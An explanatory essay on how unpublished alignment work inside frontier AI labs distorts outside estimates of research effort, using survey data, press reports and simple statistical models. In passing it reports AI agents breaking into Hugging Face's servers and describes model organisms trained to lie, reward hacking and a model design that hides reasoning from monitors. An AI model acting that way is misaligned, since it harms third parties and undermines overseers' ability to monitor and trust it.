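# How unpublished alignment work inside frontier AI labs distorts outside estimates of research effort

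## What outsiders count and what they cannot see

Alignment work is technical work meant to make AI systems act as intended. Much of it happens inside a handful of companies that also sell the systems. Outsiders regularly count papers, researchers and job openings to estimate how much alignment work there is and how it is divided among topics. These counts are incomplete because the companies release only part of what their staff do, and the gaps are larger for some topics than for others.

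Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though which companies qualify is partly a matter of judgment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked for firms whose training runs use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation and settled on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It acknowledges that Meta, Microsoft and other parts of Google would qualify by some of the same tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), an annual survey of the field's public output, has separate entries for Meta and xAI.

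The two surveys also cover slightly different fields. Delaney and colleagues counted research on "safe AI development", which is broader than alignment because it covers large-scale misuse as well as accidents. Arb Research leaves misuse out.

Outsiders usually sort alignment work by agenda, a line of research with its own problem and methods. Interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, is one agenda. Another is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a human judges between them. The boundaries of an agenda can be vague. Arb Research's *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction over many papers and organisations, which may share methods, aims or just a circle of collaborators. Its examples range from Anthropic's tightly organised Circuits work to "iterative alignment", an enormous, leaderless effort to improve models'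 behaviour by training on their outputs. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would not give the size of the field.

People compare the labour that goes into research agendas using the full-time equivalent, or FTE. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, defines it as the hours spent on research in some period divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Two people who each spend half their week on debate make one FTE on debate. Measuring this properly takes something like timesheets, which outsiders don't have, so their figures are educated guesses, some of them given as wide ranges. For unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, Arb Research estimates 10 to 50 FTEs.

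### Why anyone wants a count

Delaney and colleagues argued that a foundation or government that ignores what the companies are doing may pay for work that already exists, and loses the chance to fund different approaches. From their survey, they named three areas that may move slowly without outside money or effort: model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to show a bad trait so that they can study it), safety among interacting AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They also warned against choosing grants from their survey alone, since it leaves out how promising an approach is and whether it might do harm.

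Judgements about which research is neglected also shape careers. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, whose new nonprofit, Resolution, is hiring people for a portfolio of "neglected research bets". Irving is a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, so he has at least seen two of the labs from the inside, unlike most people who call an agenda neglected.

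The interest in these counts comes from a rule of thumb in effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good: the fewer resources a cause already has, the more the next person or dollar achieves there. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, explains that where society already invests heavily, someone has taken up the best projects and the weaker ones remain. He suspects that people count resources mainly because resources are easy to count, and he argues that it is difficult to infer the value of one more worker from that count. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* is more sceptical, arguing that diminishing returns do not guarantee a better payoff in the more neglected field and may be less common than people assume.

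So the rule is rough even with good numbers, and in alignment people apply it to numbers that omit an unknown amount of the work.

### Four kinds of work a count can miss

A count can miss work because it is unpublished, confidential, part of building a product, or published as something other than a paper. One project can easily fit three of these descriptions.

Unpublished work is work whose results nobody has released, whether or not anyone decided to keep them secret. For example, a team might try a new training method, find that it doesn't help, note the failure in an internal document and move on without ever deciding to keep it secret. Delaney and colleagues mention, among weightier reasons for not publishing, that a company may not want to go through the process of writing a paper.

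Confidential work is work that staff may not describe outside the company. Anthropic blacked out parts of its report on the sabotage risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model because they would directly increase the risk of misuse or were commercially sensitive. The company's technical employees can read the full version. Outside reviewers sometimes see unpublished material too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw five passages that are missing from the public version of the report it reviewed, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

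Redactions at least show readers that something is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists "[Appendix redacted]" in its table of contents. Redacted material can be important. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic redacted in full from a later report, although a critique by its own model, Claude, ranked the incident among the most informative about model alignment. Readers get no such sign of an abandoned experiment described in an internal document.

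Product-embedded work is alignment work that people do while training, testing or running a commercial model, often without a safety title. For example, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* advertised a job training language models towards better moral reasoning, improved honesty and good character, which the company filed under "AI Research & Engineering". At Meta, according to Arb Research, safety is "integrated into" capabilities research, which makes it hard to say who there is a safety researcher. Arb Research also puts the labour behind iterative alignment at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". At most labs, this work falls to the post-training teams, which shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. The qualifier is fair because those teams also make models more useful and more pleasant to talk to, and outsiders cannot tell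 how much of their time goes to alignment.

Some public work isn't published as papers. Blog posts can contain serious research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released on Anthropic's alignment blog, assessed the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models. Labs also include research in system cards, the reports they publish with their models. OpenAI's run to 60 pages and, in Arb Research's judgement, contain a large amount of its public safety work. Other work is released as code, such as Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models. A patient outsider can find all of this, but counting only papers misses it, which Delaney and colleagues list among the limits of their method.

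Arb Research looked more widely, at blog posts as well as papers, but reports that it still mostly caught "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. *Methodology* adds that the resulting picture is "off by some additional unknown factor" because Arb used only public information, and it does not estimate the size of that factor.

### One employee, four records

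Suppose a researcher named Ruth works at a frontier lab and spends half of her year making its commercial model more honest. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty* describes this kind of work, which includes filtering training data for accuracy, building classifiers that catch likely fabrications, and designing training exercises that reward truthful answers and penalise invented ones. Ruth spends the other half on a study with model organisms, in which she trains a small model to lie about its instructions and then tests whether questioning can expose the lie. Her lab has not released the study.

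| Record | Honesty work on the product | Unreleased study |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's actual year | 0.5 FTE | 0.5 FTE |
| Paper count | 0 | 0 |
| Team-page count | 1 person or 0 | 0 |
| Job-posting count | 1 advertisement, no person | 0 |
| A close colleague | about half her time | about half her time, or no answer |

If Ruth's study comes out next year, it will add one paper on model organisms to the count, dated to a year in which she may have been doing something else. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in its single best-fitting category, so the study would not also count as honesty research. They would have left it out if its first author had listed a university and the company had not posted it on its own website. Her product work adds nothing to the count whether or not the study is published.

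A headcount based on the team page depends heavily on team names and job titles. If Ruth's group has "alignment" in its name, someone counting staff will probably record her as one full-time person working on honesty, which doubles her actual time on it, and record nobody for model organisms. If her title is just "research engineer", she may not be counted at all. The honesty job in Anthropic's advertisement was in a team called Finetuning Alignment. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, and none of them has that name or mentions honesty. An outsider can't easily tell whether the team had been renamed, was part of one of the thirteen, or was missing from the list.

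A job advertisement shows that a lab wants to hire, which is only loosely related to who already works there. Anthropic wrote in the honesty advertisement that it had filled its headcount for 2025 and was leaving the form open because it expected the team to grow. Someone counting openings would have recorded a vacancy when there was none, and would not have learned how many researchers like Ruth the team already employed. Ruth's study would not appear in this count, since nobody advertised for it.

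The colleague at the next desk knows more than any of these records show. She could say that Ruth splits her time roughly evenly and that the study has taken up most of the spring. But she may not be allowed to mention the study, in which case a careful outsider could conclude that Ruth works only on honesty. She also knows much more about the people who work near her than about the rest of the company.

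### Effort, results and coverage

An exactly correct count of Ruth's year, with half an FTE on honesty and half on model organisms, would show how many people work on each. It would not show how much anyone had learned. Her study may have failed, and a few weeks of fixing the product may have taught her more about why models make things up. The count would also not show whether the problem is covered, meaning that the work under way would deal with it if the work went well. Effort, results and coverage are different measures, and any one can be high while another is low. People arguing about neglect often switch from one to another without anybody noticing.

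In June 2026, two people who work in AI safety published a forum post, *PSA*, claiming that almost nobody is directly working on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, which is betting on theoretical research; probably a newly announced group called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. They described much of the rest of the field, including policy work and tests for dangerous capabilities, as indirect. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work.

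A better census would not settle this disagreement, because it was about whom to count. The reply's writer included people who align existing models, on the view that many of their techniques will remain important for more powerful ones. The authors had mostly left such people out. They partly conceded the point when they edited the post, calling their original title unnecessarily provocative and saying that they had no strong opinion on where exactly to draw the line.

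Another commenter under *PSA* wrote that people who make production models more honest are learning lessons about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work humans can't fully check, but sadly don't publish those lessons. Ruth's case fits this almost exactly. Someone else replied that people who tinker with a model's standing instructions are not meaningfully working on the kind of alignment the post was about. Both could be right, because the first point is about what staff have learned and the second is about whether some of that work bears on superintelligence at all. Someone also commented that people inside the labs probably have relevant private information but also have extra incentives that bias their judgement, so asking them would help less than one might hope.

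The usual definition of neglect makes it easy to confuse effort with coverage. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which asks how many people or dollars are going to a problem. The essay proposes asking instead how many are going to a particular solution, because many people can work on a problem in ineffective ways. In honesty research, for example, a hundred researchers might be teaching chatbots not to invent citations while nobody studied models that know the truth and conceal it. Honesty would look crowded if we counted effort. But whether the more worrying part of it was covered at all would depend on how far lessons about invented citations carry over to deliberate lying, which a headcount can't show.

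If a researcher finds a way to make her employer's model reliably honest and the employer keeps the method private, the problem may be solved for that model but no other. A funder who then pays a university group to find the same method is duplicating work, but the money could still be well spent because the group's result could help people who use competitors' models.

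## Why alignment work inside labs stays out of sight

Labs keep alignment work internal for several reasons. Each reason hides some agendas more than others, so knowing the reasons gives some idea of where a count is most wrong. Delaney and colleagues point out that competitors, adversaries and foreign governments could use the results. They were reasoning from companies' incentives, without seeing any lab's actual decisions. Press reports and the labs' own statements have since provided some of that information.

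### Commercial value

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It also made models much more helpful, because a model trained this way responds to what the user is asking for instead of just continuing the text. So a lab that finds a better way to collect or use this feedback has improved its product, and publishing the method would let competitors make the same improvement.

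Much honesty research also has commercial value, because customers in medicine or finance will pay more for a model that invents fewer answers. Commercial secrecy therefore probably hides a lot of the work on human feedback and honesty. It probably hides less of the work on debate, which is too early-stage to help a current product, and on curbing a model's tendency to seek power, some of which would make the model less useful. But labs also have less commercial reason to do this work, so a low count of it may be roughly right.

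Delaney and colleagues call interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but they also expect a better understanding of models to help companies design more useful ones. If that happens on a large scale, labs may become more guarded about publishing this research.

Safety researchers and competitors sometimes want the same information about a model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes a leak investigation that began after a September 2026 article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to humans. Outsiders need to know about the design to judge whether anyone can still monitor that reasoning, and competitors need the same information to copy it. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent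 reviews*, a person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators described the same overlap and said it can lead to arguments and redactions.

### Attackers and foreign governments

Robustness research is work on keeping a model's behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs. If a lab publishes how its filter for bioweapons requests works and which phrasings still get past it, people seeking that help may use the details to evade the filter. Delaney and colleagues think that this risk makes robustness research especially likely to stay unpublished, and that the field may therefore be less neglected than its paper count implies.

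That argument applies to only part of robustness research. Robustness also includes getting a driverless car to recognise a stop sign of an unfamiliar shape, and publishing that work would not help an attacker. A count of published work therefore probably misses a larger share of the research on hostile inputs than of the research on unusual ones, and a single figure for "robustness" does not show this difference.

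Some people worry more broadly that publishing research speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, whether or not any attacker reads it. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever took this view in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, although it still gave academic and research institutions information to help develop safeguards.

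*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with no commercial model to protect, would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This was partly because insights about alignment might also advance AI capabilities and partly because explaining them took time away from research.

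That policy soon affected how people read paper counts. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found few on reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, or on interruptibility, the ability of people to safely stop a system. They suggested that decisions not to publish might explain some of the shortfall. This was only a reasonable guess, because MIRI was their one example of an organisation with such a policy.

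There is less evidence that national security keeps work unpublished. Delaney and colleagues say only that making results available to foreign governments might have security implications. The obvious examples are methods for removing weapons knowledge from a model and tests of whether a model can help design weapons, which belong more to their wider field of safe AI development than to alignment. Within alignment in the narrow sense, the most likely example is work on models for military or intelligence use, which have to be very reliable and which few people may discuss. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google DeepMind engineer resigned in 2026 over the company's military work, citing a classified Pentagon AI deal among other things. Public counts will not include any alignment work done under such a deal.

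### Legal exposure

Delaney and colleagues raise the concern that research on model organisms of misalignment could increase a lab's legal liability. If a lab's own experiments show how its models could become deceptive, a court may be more likely to find the lab negligent for a later failure. Lawmakers could also use the experiments as evidence for new rules.

A lab can protect a valuable training method from competitors by not publishing it, but secrecy does little to reduce the legal risk in the negligence argument. That risk comes from the company's knowledge, which an internal document can establish about as well as a published one. A nervous legal department might therefore prefer that nobody run the experiment. Where liability is the main worry, a low count for model organisms could reflect work that never happened. In that case, an outsider who raised the figure to allow for unpublished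 work would make it less accurate.

Records of how people use a live product are different because the company collects them anyway and only has to decide whether to share them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, call secrecy about these records an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition. Detailed logs can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulative behaviour. This secrecy most hinders research that depends on watching real users, such as studies of whether a chatbot flatters people or steers their opinions.

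### The cost of writing a paper

Publishing a paper takes weeks of extra experiments, figures and revisions, and the researcher's employer may care more about the next model. As a result, failed experiments go unpublished, and so do small improvements that are useful inside the company but too dependent on its own data and tools to interest anyone outside.

Some alignment research is harder to write up than others. A new way of reading a model's internal workings makes a natural paper, with a method, a result and some pictures. It is harder to write a paper about forty small changes to the training data that together made a model somewhat less likely to bluff, though that project may have taken more people.

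Formal review adds to the work of publishing. If a researcher needs several managers to approve a paper and then has to wait months to release it, a result that was barely worth writing up no longer is. Output can therefore fall even if managers reject nothing, so outsiders could not explain the drop by looking for blocked papers.

### How alignment becomes part of the product

Post-training staff train a model on example answers and on feedback from people and other models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against a written set of principles. Testers then look for failures before release. After release, other staff run filters and watch the logs, and what they find goes into the next round of training.

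Suppose users complain that a chatbot agrees with whatever they say, as many real chatbots have done. Someone finds the pattern in the logs. A post-training engineer rewrites the instructions for human raters so that the raters stop rewarding flattery, then retrains the model. A tester adds a few hundred questions containing false claims to the checks that every new version must pass. After the release, someone tracks whether the complaints fall.

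All of these people have worked on honesty. But companies tend to name teams after a stage of production, such as post-training or evaluation, and the manager who approved the work may have justified it, accurately, as an improvement in answer quality. Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable. People whose work does both have no particular need to call it safety.

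Research teams, like products, can lack a safety label. Google DeepMind has had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, some of whose work probably bears on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The team does not describe its work as safety research, so someone searching for multi-agent safety could easily miss it, even though its name is public.

Monitoring and filtering show how large the gap between published and internal work can get. Strauss and colleagues gathered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, found only four on moderation and filtering, and concluded that these widely deployed safeguards remain "virtually unresearched". That may be true of public research, but somebody had to build the filters, measure how often they fail and decide what to change, and much of that would count as research if a university group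 did it. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and an excessive focus on existential risk, and they may be right that companies study real-world harms too little. But the database would contain just as few papers if companies studied those harms without publishing the results.

Some of this hidden work isn't alignment. A filter that blocks spam, for example, doesn't make the underlying model better at acting as intended.

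Embedding mostly hides work on human feedback, honesty, everyday robustness and monitoring. It hides less work on model organisms and debate. Model organism experiments usually use simpler models than the commercial ones, and their findings are less useful for improving a product. Debate doesn't have much of a place in production schedules yet. When a lab does work on either, it has probably set up a separate research project, with a name that an outsider would recognise if the lab mentioned it.

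### Publication and confidentiality rules at the labs

#### Google DeepMind

Google has tightened its publication rules at least twice. Early in 2023 it decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fox Business. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy at Google DeepMind. Its sources were seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new policies included embargoing certain papers for six months and requiring several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

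The reported examples are a problem for anyone who relies on published results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The work on OpenAI's models apparently included an analysis of security flaws. According to ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, people inside DeepMind worried that publishing it would look like retaliation. DeepMind responded that it gives an affected company time to act before publishing such findings, and that it has published some security papers this way.

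ZDNet Korea also reports that DeepMind said it publishes hundreds of papers, while insiders said papers on generative AI had become practically impossible to publish. Both could be close to the truth, since DeepMind works on many other subjects, including proteins. But frontier labs are mostly trying to align generative models, so the hundreds of papers are less reassuring than they sound. However, none of the reported examples was about interpretability or debate, where the rules may be less strict.

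Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published AI research between 2023 and 2024, and offered two explanations. The company may be holding papers back to protect its position, or it may be producing fewer because it has changed from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini, Google's commercial model. A finished paper under embargo may appear six months late, and an annual count would then include it, but in the wrong year. If a researcher moved to Gemini before writing a paper, the paper may never appear, and the research may have stopped too.

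In 2026, researchers in Britain protested against a clause in their Google DeepMind contracts that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, IBTimes UK reports. Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later it said it had removed the post-employment restriction for new hires, but it has not changed existing contracts. British law voids these terms where they would stop a protected disclosure, such as one about crime or danger to health.

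Such a clause restricts criticism but not descriptions of research, and some statements are both. "There were two of us working on debate, and nobody senior cared" would help someone counting researchers, but it also criticizes the employer and seems unlikely to qualify as a protected disclosure. A former employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to say may say nothing.

#### OpenAI

The public evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from disputes over what staff told outsiders. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in 2024 that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Izmailov had spent time on that team before moving to work on reasoning. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation,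 saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" but gave few specifics, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni, who denied leaking intellectual property, wrote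 that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI says that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints at length, adds that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts who is right, but this hardly matters for a count of alignment work, because either version gives employees a reason to be careful when a stranger asks how many colleagues work on scalable oversight, even if answering would break no rule.

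#### Anthropic and outside evaluators

The clearest recent evidence about Anthropic concerns the outside evaluators it lets in, not its review of its own researchers' papers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

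Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

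In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said that the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, but that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators in had influenced their judgement calls.

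An evaluator who had worked inside several labs would be unusually well placed to compare how much work each does on a given agenda. The labs have discussed preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, because they fear losing secrets to rivals. The precaution is understandable, but it would leave fewer people able to make the comparison.

### Why labs publish anyway

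Labs still publish a good deal, partly for commercial reasons. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to attract customers and talented staff. Impressive interpretability research is especially useful for hiring, because technical people can recognise its quality, while most customers will never hear of it.

Researchers also want credit. Their next job may depend on published work, and some researchers affected by Google DeepMind's stricter rules complained that the rules damaged their careers. A few left, according to ZDNet Korea. A lab that wants to keep good researchers therefore has a reason to let them publish something, and work that helps neither rivals nor attackers is the least likely to hurt the lab.

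A lab may also publish a safety method because it hopes other labs will adopt it. In its statement on the dismissals, OpenAI agreed that keeping frontier models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, and it pointed to monitoring research and tests it had released. A lab that wants its competitors to keep their models open to monitoring has to tell them how to measure this. But OpenAI was also citing the releases to defend its record. They show that it has done some work on monitoring, perhaps a lot, without showing how many people did it.

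These incentives favour interpretability most clearly. It attracts recruits, reveals little that attackers could use and makes good papers, so its share of published work is probably larger than its share of the work done inside labs. The effect may differ by company. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers they found, and they wonder whether the company's own values and history explain this better than incentives common to all labs.

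Labs publicize evaluations more selectively. A company has good reason to publish tests that its model passes and to develop tests that regulators might adopt, but a failed test could hurt its reputation. Published evaluations may therefore overstate both how much of a lab's effort goes into testing and how well its models do. Published work may understate research on model organisms, because a company that announces it has deliberately built a deceptive model may alarm people who don't read why it did so.

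Selective publication can also mislead outsiders about how a lab divides its effort within a single agenda. Debate and RLHF are both ways of improving human feedback, but RLHF has much more commercial value. If a lab had five people working on debate who published everything, and a hundred improving RLHF who published nothing, an outsider reading its papers would conclude that the lab was mainly interested in debate.

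## How hidden work biases a count: the arithmetic

Effort on an agenda comes from the frontier labs and from everyone else, meaning universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Suppose, generously, that an outsider finds all the work done outside the labs but only part of the work done inside them. The part of the real effort that a count picks up is the visible share, and here only the labs' visible share matters, because the outsider misses nothing elsewhere. Then:

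counted effort = outside effort + (visible share × lab effort)

The real total is outside effort plus all lab effort, so the count falls short by (1 − visible share) × lab effort. That shortfall is never negative, so hidden work always makes the total look smaller than it is.

A count that misses hidden work can still rank the agendas correctly. If every agenda had the same visible share and the same ratio of lab work to outside work, the count would understate them all by the same percentage. A funder who only wanted to know which agenda was smallest could then use the count without correcting it.

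Neither condition is likely to hold. Labs have more reason to hide work on human feedback than work on interpretability, and they do far more of some kinds of work than universities do. The second difference is enough to distort a comparison, even if labs are equally secretive about every agenda. Suppose two agendas have 100 FTEs each, and outsiders can see half of the lab work on both. If the first has 80 FTEs outside the labs and 20 inside, the count is 90. If the second has 20 outside and 80 inside, the count is 60.

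### Three invented agendas

The figures in this table are invented. They show what happens when both the mix and the visible share differ.

| Agenda | Outside FTEs | Lab FTEs | Visible share | Counted effort | Real effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0.8 | 148 | 160 |
| B | 40 | 150 | 0.2 | 70 | 190 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 25 | 30 |

A has more than twice as many people as B in the count, but B is actually the largest of the three agendas. The order changes because B has 108 more hidden FTEs than A, which exceeds A's lead of 78 in the count. A funder who moved money from A to B because B looked neglected would be adding to the agenda that already has the most people.

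C is small both in the count and in reality. The count includes 5 lab FTEs on C, and C would match A's real total only if those 5 were the visible part of 140, a visible share under 4%. So a count can support the claim that an agenda is small without anyone knowing the exact visible share, provided the gap is wide enough. The count still overstates C's proportion of the whole field, at about 10% instead of 8%, so C is slightly more neglected relative to the rest than it looks.

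The comparison between A and B is much more sensitive to the visible share. An outsider sees 30 lab FTEs on B. If those are a fifth of the real number, B is larger than A. If they are three-tenths, B has 140 FTEs in all and A is larger. The two tie at a quarter, and an outsider is very unlikely to know the visible share precisely enough to tell a fifth from three-tenths.

### Why the count can't supply its own correction

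Statisticians face the same problem with unreported injuries and infections. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual model, in which the average number of reports equals the true rate of events multiplied by the probability that an event is reported. An average of 30 reports could come from 30 events, all reported, or from 300 events with one in ten reported. Collecting more reports doesn't show which is the case.

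Knowing roughly what drives reporting doesn't help much either. In one simulation by Brennan and colleagues, with fifty observations, one known factor drove the events and another drove the reporting. The estimates were too noisy to show whether the second factor made reporting more or less likely. The problem gets worse when the same factor drives both, as commercial value often does in alignment.

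Information from outside the count does help. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which applies its method to tuberculosis, names two sources: a set of cases where the reporting is known to be complete, or an informed prior judgement about the reporting rate. For alignment, the first would be something like one lab disclosing how many people it has on each agenda. Without such data, outsiders have to rely on judgement about the reporting rate.

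Economists have asked firms what they leave unpatented, and the answers give some idea of how much visible shares can vary. De Rassenfosse (2025) reviews the results in *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* In a survey of 604 of Europe's largest industrial firms in the early 1990s, the firms patented about 36% of their new products but only 25% of their new processes. For pharmaceutical products the figure was close to 80%. De Rassenfosse attributes the gap between products and processes to secrecy, since competitors can take a product apart but a firm can keep its manufacturing process secret. In this respect, a method for training a model is more like a process than a product.

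The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to alignment, because a paper doesn't give its owner a legal monopoly as a patent does. The spread between them is more useful. If firms' willingness to disclose can differ threefold between kinds of invention, a similar difference between debate and RLHF would not be surprising. The percentages also depend on the method used. A study of inventions that won an industry award found that only 10% were patented.

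Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. De Rassenfosse (2010), in *Productivity and propensity*, points out that the ratio of patents to research spending depends both on how much firms invent and on how much of that they patent. Papers per researcher have the same problem. If a lab doubled its staff on an agenda and halved the visible share of their work, its contribution to the count would not change.

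### What zero papers can prove

Finding no papers on an agenda suggests that it is neglected, but how strongly depends on how many papers a team working on it would have released in the period searched. Delaney and colleagues, who searched from January 2022 to July 2024, found two categories with no papers.

Suppose that n researchers at a lab work on an agenda and each finishes r papers a year, with joint papers split between their authors. The lab releases a fraction q of the papers, and an outsider searches T years of output. On average the outsider should find n × r × q × T papers. A Poisson model, which assumes that papers appear independently and at a steady average rate, then gives the chance of finding none:

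chance of zero papers = exp(−nrqT)

Five researchers who each finish one paper every two years will together finish an average of 6.25 papers in two and a half years. If their lab releases half of those papers, an outsider searching that period has about a 4% chance of finding none, so finding none would be good evidence that no such team exists. If the lab releases a tenth, the chance is about 54%, and finding none would be only weak evidence.

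The same formula gives an upper limit on the size of a hidden team. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients in a trial had a certain side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is 3/n. Likewise, finding no papers rules out, with 95% confidence, any team that would have released three or more on average. With the figures above, that excludes a team of five if the lab releases half its papers. If it releases a tenth, a team of 23 could still exist.

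But 4% is the chance of finding no papers if the team exists, and a funder wants to know the chance that the team exists after a search finds no papers. *Invasive species eradication* describes the same problem for ecologists, who have to judge whether they have wiped out a species when their final surveys find none. The chance that the team exists depends on what the funder believed before the search. Suppose the funder thought the lab was equally likely to have a five-person team or nobody. After finding no papers, the funder should put the chance of a team at about 4% if the lab releases half its papers, but about 35% if it releases a tenth.

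### Where the zero-papers model fails

Most of the model's assumptions fail in the same direction, making a zero weaker evidence than the formula implies.

*Researchers don't all publish at the same rate.* *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (2019) found that a single Poisson distribution did not fit researchers' yearly output, because of a long tail of very productive people, but did fit groups with similar publishing histories. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) also rejected the Poisson model for its counts in favour of one that allows more variation. For the same average, more variation between teams makes it more likely that a team publishes nothing. Suppose that half of all five-person teams would release 5.6 papers on average over the period and the other half 0.6. The overall average is still 3.1, but the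 chance of zero papers rises from 4% to about 27%, nearly all of it from the less productive teams.

Labs don't decide on each paper separately, because their reasons for silence often apply to a whole topic. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions, for example, the worry that published test material could contaminate data. If a lab has a 50% chance of allowing papers on a topic and a 50% chance of blocking them all, it still releases half on average, but the chance that it releases none rises from 4% to 50%. This is probably the most serious failure, because searching over more years helps only if the policy might have changed in that time.

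*Papers come out late.* If the five researchers began when the search window opened, and each paper takes a year to appear, the outsider has searched only a year and a half of their output. The chance of finding no papers is then about 15%, even if the lab releases half of their work. Waiting recovers the late papers but not the ones that never appear, which is why *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) allows for under-reporting as well as delay.

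*Searches miss papers that are public.* Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024) shared the survey by Delaney and colleagues. Arthur Conmy commented that the survey's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability, the area he knew. A search that misses half the papers has the same effect as a lab that releases half as many, and raises 4% to about 21%. Some topics will also be easier to find than others. Ecologists have the same problem when counting animals, and *Capitalising on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances* (2014) gives each species its own factor, which covers both how conspicuous it is and how much attention observers pay to it. Research on debate is easier to find than research on multi-agent safety because it usually has "debate" in the title.

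Engineers who improve a model's honesty as part of post-training may write almost no papers, which would put r close to zero. If so, the chance of finding no papers is close to 100%, regardless of how many engineers there are or how open the lab is. Finding no papers can be evidence against a hidden research team, but it is almost no evidence about how much alignment work is done as part of product development.

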